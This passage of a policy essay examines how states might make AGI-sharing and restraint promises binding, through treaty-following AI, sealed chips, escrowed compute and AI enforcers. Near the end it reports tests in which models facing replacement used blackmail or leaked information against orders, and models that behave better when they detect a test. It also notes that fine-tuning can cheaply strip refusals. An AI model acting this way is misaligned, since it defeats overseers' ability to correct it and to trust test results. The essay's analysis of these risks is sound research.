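Governments might one day let AI systems bargain for them in such disputes. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) mentions Powell's argument that indivisibility may cause conflict only because the parties cannot commit to a gamble. If AI systems could bind themselves more firmly than governments can, they might be able to settle disputes by lot where governments could not.

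*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) set out a research agenda for preventing conflict between powerful AI systems. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published it, has since proposed that such systems could honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. They would bargain exactly as they otherwise would, and use the simulation only if bargaining failed.

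One advantage of a simulated war over a draw is that the two sides do not have to agree on the odds beforehand. Even if they are so confident that no odds would satisfy them both, each could still expect to win the simulation. However, they would have to agree on how to simulate the war and enter accurate information about their forces. A weapon that works only as a surprise would be hard to include, unless neither side could see what the other had entered.

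The Center also describes a more limited version. Suppose one AI demands half of the influence over a future superintelligence, and another demands 80 percent and threatens to set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. They could agree in advance that, if their demands conflict, each will try to take over without using the device. They would still fight, but with less damage, like the students who limited the losses from their contests.

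An AI that expects a milder conflict has less to fear from a breakdown in bargaining, so it might demand more. The Center proposes that each side take part only if the other's demands are the same as they would have been without the agreement. Each side must therefore verify what the other would have done in a situation that never arose. The Center lists whether such agreements can work without precise verification as an open problem. Greater intelligence may not be enough to solve this problem. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) argue in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that even very capable AI systems might fail to avoid conflicts that leave all of them worse off.

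A government would also have to let its AI accept defeat. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that an AI's commitments may be credible only to the extent that humans cannot intervene. If leaders could overrule their AI after losing a draw, the rival would have little more reason to trust the AI than to trust the leaders. If the leaders could not overrule it, they would have given up control over a decision that might end their country's independence. An AI that could bind itself to accept a lost draw could also make more credible threats, such as committing to attack any rival that refused its terms.

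## What could make a promise to share binding

Payments, joint projects and draws all depend on a promise that one state could later gain by breaking. A leader might stop paying, a partner might seize the shared project, and the loser of a draw might attack. No court can enforce such promises, so states would need a substitute that worked even against a state with AGI.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) address the hardest part of this problem, which is how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use AGI to threaten their survival, even if it could easily do so. They call such an attack on a country's survival "trampling". A promise not to trample is narrower than a promise to share, since a country can be safe and still receive none of the income from AGI. But a promise to share is worth little without a promise not to trample, because a state that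 can trample its rival can also stop paying that rival.

Patell and Guest argue that restraint would serve American interests, because even a war that the United States would probably win could do it great harm. They focus on the government, although private companies build the AI, because the government can buy it and rivals may see little difference between the two. Chinese military researchers, for example, saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program mastered the board game Go, as an extension of American state power.

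### Why a dominant state is hard to bind

A penalty that would hurt the United States today might be trivial once it had AGI. If its economy had grown tenfold, a fine equal to a year of its present income would be only about five weeks of its new income. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem.

They also describe a type shift problem, which is that a government's aims may change. Signalling models usually assume that a government's "type", meaning whatever others cannot observe about it, stays the same. The relevant trait here is how much a government would want to exploit a decisive strategic advantage. New leaders take office, and those who remain may become more ambitious as domination comes within reach. No official has ever held that much power, so a rival can learn little from today's officials' behaviour about how they would use it.

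### Four kinds of costly signal

A government can make its promises more believable by attaching costs to them, which political scientists call costly signalling. Patell and Guest examine four kinds of cost, using Quek's 2021 classification. The kinds differ in when the government incurs the cost and whether keeping its word lets it avoid or recover that cost.

In their formal model, state A is about to gain a decisive advantage, and state B must decide whether to attack before that happens. A's government may be restrained, in which case it would gain nothing by trampling B, or aggressive, and B doesn't know which. Suppose each side would lose 4 in a preventive war. If A later tramples B, B loses 10 and an aggressive A gains 8. If A leaves B alone, both get 0.

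A state ties its hands when it arranges to suffer a penalty only if it breaks its promise. In this example, any penalty above 8 keeps the peace, because even an aggressive A would then lose by trampling B. With a penalty of 5, it would still gain 3. Both kinds of government would make the promise to avoid a war, so B learns nothing about A's aims from the promise and is reassured only by the size of the penalty.

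The usual penalty for breaking a promise is a damaged reputation. A president could publicly vow to respect other countries' sovereignty, and voters and foreign governments could punish the president for breaking that vow. But American voters might not mind a broken promise to an adversary, especially if their country gained from it. Foreign governments usually punish a state by treating it worse in later dealings, which a dominant state could ignore. Patell and Guest think a ruined reputation would still hurt the United States, but probably not enough to make a promise to share binding.

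A sunk cost is one that A pays now, whatever it does later. In the example, a restrained A would pay up to 4 to avoid a war. An aggressive A would pay up to 12, because the payment both avoids the war and lets it try to dominate B. An aggressive A would therefore match any payment a restrained A would make. The same is true of money that A gives B before A has AGI. B can keep the money, but the payment doesn't show what A will do next.

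Installment costs, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad, fall due later whatever the state does. Like sunk costs, they fail to bind A, because an aggressive A would accept them and still break its promise to B.

A reducible cost is one that a state pays now and can partly or wholly recover later. Quek's example is building bomb shelters, which would reduce a country's losses in a war and so make its threat to fight more credible. To signal restraint, a state would instead need a cost that it recovers by not attacking, such as a deposit. In the example with A and B, the deposit would have to be worth more than 8, like the penalty for broken promises, but B would not have to rely on voters or foreign governments to punish A.

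The model can also include a change in A's aims. Suppose B is sure that A is restrained today but thinks it may turn aggressive, and the penalty is too small to deter it if it does. B then attacks if the chance of that change is above 40 percent, which is what B would lose by fighting divided by what it would lose if A dominated it. In the model, a penalty above 8 would remove this danger. In reality, a government whose aims had changed might value domination at far more than 8, so B could not be sure that any particular penalty was large enough.

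### Laws and appointments

Patell and Guest also suggest steps the United States could take soon. It could appoint officials with a record of restraint, give Congress more control over secret weapons programmes, and require the president to consult Congress before a first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. Each step would somewhat increase the domestic political penalty for breaking a promise.

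Whether such laws covered an attack by AI systems would depend on their wording. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required consultation before a "significant armed conflict", defined as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. An attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. Covert action is even harder to control, because existing law lets a president limit notice to a small group of congressional leaders, or delay it.

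Some of these reforms could also alarm the governments they were meant to reassure. Those governments might take a new law on weapons invented by AI as a sign that the United States expected to have such weapons soon.

### Removing the option to break a promise

A state could try to make breaking its promise impossible, instead of just harmful to itself. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The United States might build only AI that lacked the abilities needed for trampling, such as designing radically new weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Or it might build AI that had these abilities but refused to use them, even if the government ordered it to.

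Both are difficult. Dangerous abilities may appear as a by-product of general progress, so developers would have to suppress them deliberately. Users already get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent. Useful research can also have military results, so an AI that refused to design missiles could still help invent sensors and materials that make missiles better.

AI systems also help to build their successors, so a guarantee would last only if the AI refused to help build any new system without it. But developers may need to change an AI's goals if it starts to behave dangerously, and this measure would, by design, stop them. It could also make a badly chosen rule permanent.

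A rival would have to verify that every advanced American system it knew about had the promised limits, and that there were no others. It would have to keep checking, because anyone with a model's weights can cheaply train the model to stop refusing requests.

Removing a state's options can prevent it from attacking its rival, but the state can still stop paying the rival. To guarantee a promise to share, some mechanism must keep making the payments even after the government would prefer to stop.

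### AI that follows treaties

*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes AI agents that obey their government except when an order would violate a particular treaty. Before acting, such an agent would look for treaty provisions that might apply, interpret them and estimate the risk of a violation. It would refuse if the risk was too high.

Maas and Olasunkanmi recognise that a state behind in AI may doubt promises to share the benefits, because the leader could abandon them as the gap grew. They suggest that treaty-following AI could make such promises nearly irrevocable. This would work only if the AI controlled what the leader had promised to share. If officials still controlled the treasury, the AI's refusal to break the treaty would not make them send the money.

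AI is already fairly good at legal argument. In one experiment, researchers anonymously entered AI-written submissions in the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock court for students of international law. The submissions received average to superior scores, and a few were nearly perfect, though the judges found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation.

We can be less certain that the AI reasons as it claims to. Researchers asked models how to identify customary international law, which comes from what states do and accept as binding. The models described the correct method but then failed to follow it, relying on unsuitable sources such as reports by non-profit organisations. A rival government could therefore read an agent's stated reasons and still not know why the agent had acted.

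That government would also have to verify that the treaty remained part of the agents' instructions. If the rule covered only some agents, officials could give a forbidden task to another department's AI. Even an honest agent might cause disputes, because a model trained by one government might read an ambiguous clause in that government's favour.

Even imperfect treaty-following AI could prevent some conflicts. A loyal AI agent not designed to follow treaties might break one on its own initiative because it expected its government to benefit. The other state would not know whether the government had ordered the breach, and might assume it had.

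### Guarantees built into chips

States could also build the limits into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors what goes in and out. This processor could certify, for example, that a model's training had used less than a certain amount of computing power, without revealing anything else about the model. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. The chip's owner, or a group of states acting together, could set the rules the device enforced.

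The leading state could make access to its AI much harder to withdraw by letting the model run on sealed chips in the rival's possession. The rival could use the model in private but could not copy it or remove its safeguards.

This would depend on who controlled the devices' software. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could stop working unless it received regular updates, perhaps every three months. If the leader alone issued the updates, it could end the rival's access by withholding one, so the rival would need a share of control over them.

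*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Aarne and Petrie, separates guarantees that preserve the balance of power from those that protect only other states' sovereignty. To preserve the balance, states could cap the computing power used to train a model, though better algorithms would still let one of them pull ahead. Alternatively, each state could have the power to disable much of the other's AI hardware, so the one behind could demand that the leader slow down or share its technology.

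A sovereignty guarantee requires less of the leader, which could keep most of the benefits of AI if it promised not to undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents. States could write a treaty against known threats to those deterrents, such as advanced missile defence, as they have done before. But AI might invent threats that nobody had foreseen. To rule those out in the long run, inspectors might have to monitor all of a country's research.

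Any of these guarantees would require the rival to verify that the manufacturer had not built a secret weakness into the devices. Petrie and colleagues therefore want an open design and a supply chain that every party can monitor. The rival would also have to know that few powerful chips existed without the devices. For military equipment, the rival would also need assurance that the owner could not replace a sealed chip with an unrestricted one when war began.

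Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the technology is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly calls controlling AI through hardware feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice".

### Finding hidden data centres

Every limit on AI systems or chips fails if a state can build AGI at a site unknown to inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the inspectors' work into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two tasks to remain manageable. Inspectors can cut the power to a known data centre as a last resort, and new chips come from a handful of suppliers. ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the circuits of the most advanced chips, and TSMC makes almost all of the most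 advanced processors.

Hidden chips are the weak point. The research group Epoch AI has located the facilities that house about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million would remain unaccounted for.

Satellites can usually find a site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, if nobody is trying to hide it. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. A site a tenth that size has cooling equipment like that which a hospital or hotel might have on its roof, and a site a hundredth that size fits in a 12-metre container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above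 10 megawatts and missed all four below it.

If a government hides its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with the computing power of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s. A site that size may be too small to threaten a rival today, but it could become dangerous later because better algorithms steadily reduce the computing power needed for a given ability.

If inspectors could track every new chip, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. But any chips they missed could still be used years later. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and what would happen after one caught the other cheating.

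### Deposits that a dominant state could lose

The United States could back a promise of restraint by placing valuable assets in escrow with a third party, and it would lose them if it broke its word. If the assets were due back on a fixed date, it could wait until then to break the promise. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States keep a large number of AI chips in another country indefinitely and use them over the internet. If it broke its promise to a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

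The deposit would have to remain valuable after AGI arrived. Patell and Guest suggest increasing it as the American economy grew or, more speculatively, including things that AGI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. Chips might keep their value better than money because AGI would run on them. But the United States could replace the deposited chips with newer ones at home, so a rival would have to verify the country's total computing power and confirm that it could not easily do without the share held abroad.

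A state with AGI might also take its deposit back by force. The host could reduce this risk by destroying the chips as soon as it detected an attack on the rival, so that the United States would have to strike both countries at once. But the host would have to be willing to punish a state that had just shown it could defeat a great power. The United States would also have to trust the host not to seize the chips without cause.

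### Weapons that cannot strike first

Patell and Guest borrow the idea of "active shields" from the engineer Eric Drexler. These are weapons with built-in limits on their use in attack. For example, a weapon might fire only after an enemy had attacked, or shut down if it entered a particular country's airspace. States already put electronic locks on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use, but those locks restrain individual officers, whereas an active shield would have to restrain the whole military.

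A rival would have to verify that the United States could not remove the limits on its weapons and was not building unrestricted replacements. It would also need to know that the limited weapons made up a large enough part of the American arsenal, since the United States could attack with the rest.

The weapons themselves would have to detect an attack. The United States might feed them false information to unlock them for a first strike, and an enemy might do the same to keep them locked while it attacked. Each side would also have a reason, when negotiating the conditions for firing, to propose a test it secretly knew how to fool. A limit based on location would be easier to agree on, because a weapon can detect its location more easily than it can determine who started a war.

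### Automatic penalties

The United States could also arrange to lose important assets automatically if it struck first. For example, a switch might cut the power to its main military data centres. Patell and Guest see a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Under that agreement, United Nations sanctions would return after a participant formally reported a serious violation, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But the states that designed this penalty were much stronger than Iran. A state with AGI would have to accept a penalty that it could not later switch off.

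An automatic penalty can fail to trigger when A attacks, or trigger when A has not attacked. In the earlier example, the penalty had to exceed 8. If the trigger would work only half the time, A must put assets worth more than 16 at risk. If the trigger also had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each year, A would have about a 40 percent chance of losing those assets within ten years without having attacked anyone. An enemy might also fake evidence of a first strike to disarm A. A way to cancel the penalty would protect A in these cases, but A could also use it to escape punishment after a real attack.

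The rival would have to verify that the trigger worked and that A was not building new systems beyond its reach. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept escrow, active shields or automatic penalties today, and they are not sure it should.

### AI as an enforcer of agreements

The states could build an AI to enforce their agreement instead of restraining each state separately. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AGI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of goals for millions of years and to build institutions that pursued them faithfully. States with different values could design AI systems around a compromise and give them enough military power to uphold it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that this could solve commitment problems of the kind Fearon described, since no state could overturn the deal later.

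They think such an institution could be much more reliable than a human government. Its AI systems would not grow old or leave office. Engineers could test them in thousands of simulated situations and regularly restore them to their original condition. Several systems could vote on difficult decisions. If three systems each had an independent 10 percent chance of error, the majority would be wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. Voting would not help if all three had the same flaw, as copies of one model might.

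Finnveden and colleagues argue that an advanced AI could feasibly enforce such a promise, but they don't argue that this is likely. Nobody yet knows how to reliably give an advanced AI the intended goals. The enforcer would also have to be stronger than any state, so governments would have to hand over military power before one of them could win the race alone. A government that expected to win would have little reason to hand over that power.

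States could begin with an agreement meant to last a few decades and strengthen it gradually, which would make the first step less frightening. But a state that gained a decisive advantage before the enforcer was strong enough to stop it could still break the agreement.

Even perfectly reliable commitments might not prevent conflict. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes two AI systems, Alice and Bob, that can make commitments that humans cannot. For example, Alice might commit to demanding everything if she can prove that Bob would give in, and otherwise to fighting for at least half. But Alice and Bob could both make their commitments before they know enough about each other's. If Alice has committed to taking at least 50 percent and Bob to taking at least 70 percent, they fight.

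Each state may even avoid learning what the other has committed to, so that the other gains nothing by committing early. In the model, every commitment is fully credible and neither side has private information in Fearon's sense. The conflict is therefore closer to the coordination failures that Powell set aside than to either of his two explanations of war. An AI enforcer would be safer if both states agreed on its instructions before either made separate commitments.

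Present AI systems are also not reliable enough for this work. Maas and Olasunkanmi note that developers still struggle to make AI systems reliably obey any particular set of constraints. They describe tests in which leading models facing replacement or a change of goals used blackmail or leaked sensitive information, often against direct orders. Some models also behave better when they recognise a test, so good test results are weak evidence of how an AI enforcer would act in a crisis.

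An AI enforcer would need an extremely low failure rate if carrying out a single forbidden order could end another country's independence. Refusing such orders 99.9 percent of the time would not be nearly enough. If each attempt were independent, a government that tried 1,000 times would have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one order through.

### How much reassurance a rival needs

Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint would be very difficult if a rival were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it to trample others. They consider such certainty unrealistic. A rival might doubt that a decisive advantage was possible, that the United States would gain it, or that the United States would abuse it. It might also expect to catch up within a few years, so the promise would have to hold only until then. In these cases, several weak measures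 together might be enough to prevent an attack.

Such doubts could change B's decision in the earlier example, where B attacks if it sees more than a 40 percent chance that A will trample it. If B thinks A has only a 50 percent chance of gaining a decisive advantage, it attacks only if it thinks A is more than 80 percent likely to abuse that advantage. If B puts A's chance of gaining the advantage below 40 percent, it waits even if it is sure that A would abuse it.

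Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja are more pessimistic. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), as quoted by Patell and Guest, they write that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. Patell and Guest object that this overlooks the possibility of building trust deliberately. But they also doubt that present measures could reassure a government that expected the worst, so the two sides differ mainly over whether governments will be that certain of the worst.

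*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and others, predicts that states will deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. This requires less trust than a promise to share, but each state must still know how far its rival has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states may not know. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had needed far less computing power than they expected. A government that missed such an advance might act too late, and one that mistook an ordinary data centre for a secret project might attack without cause. Spies sent to check on a rival's progress could also steal its methods and speed up the race.

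A commitment device that could bind even a state certain to gain a decisive advantage would have to be in place before that state had AGI. It would have to make domination impossible, or make it harm the state more than it would be worth to the most aggressive government the state might ever have. It would also have to cover later AI systems, the weapons they helped to invent and any hidden data centres. The rival would need to confirm all this without learning how to copy the AI or where to attack, and the leader would need to know that a false alarm could not leave the leader disarmed.

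To make a promise to share binding, a commitment device would also have to put the rival's portion where the leader could not take it back. Sealed chips on the rival's territory, already running the leader's model, could secure the rival's share of today's AI, but the rival would still have to trust the leader to supply the next model.
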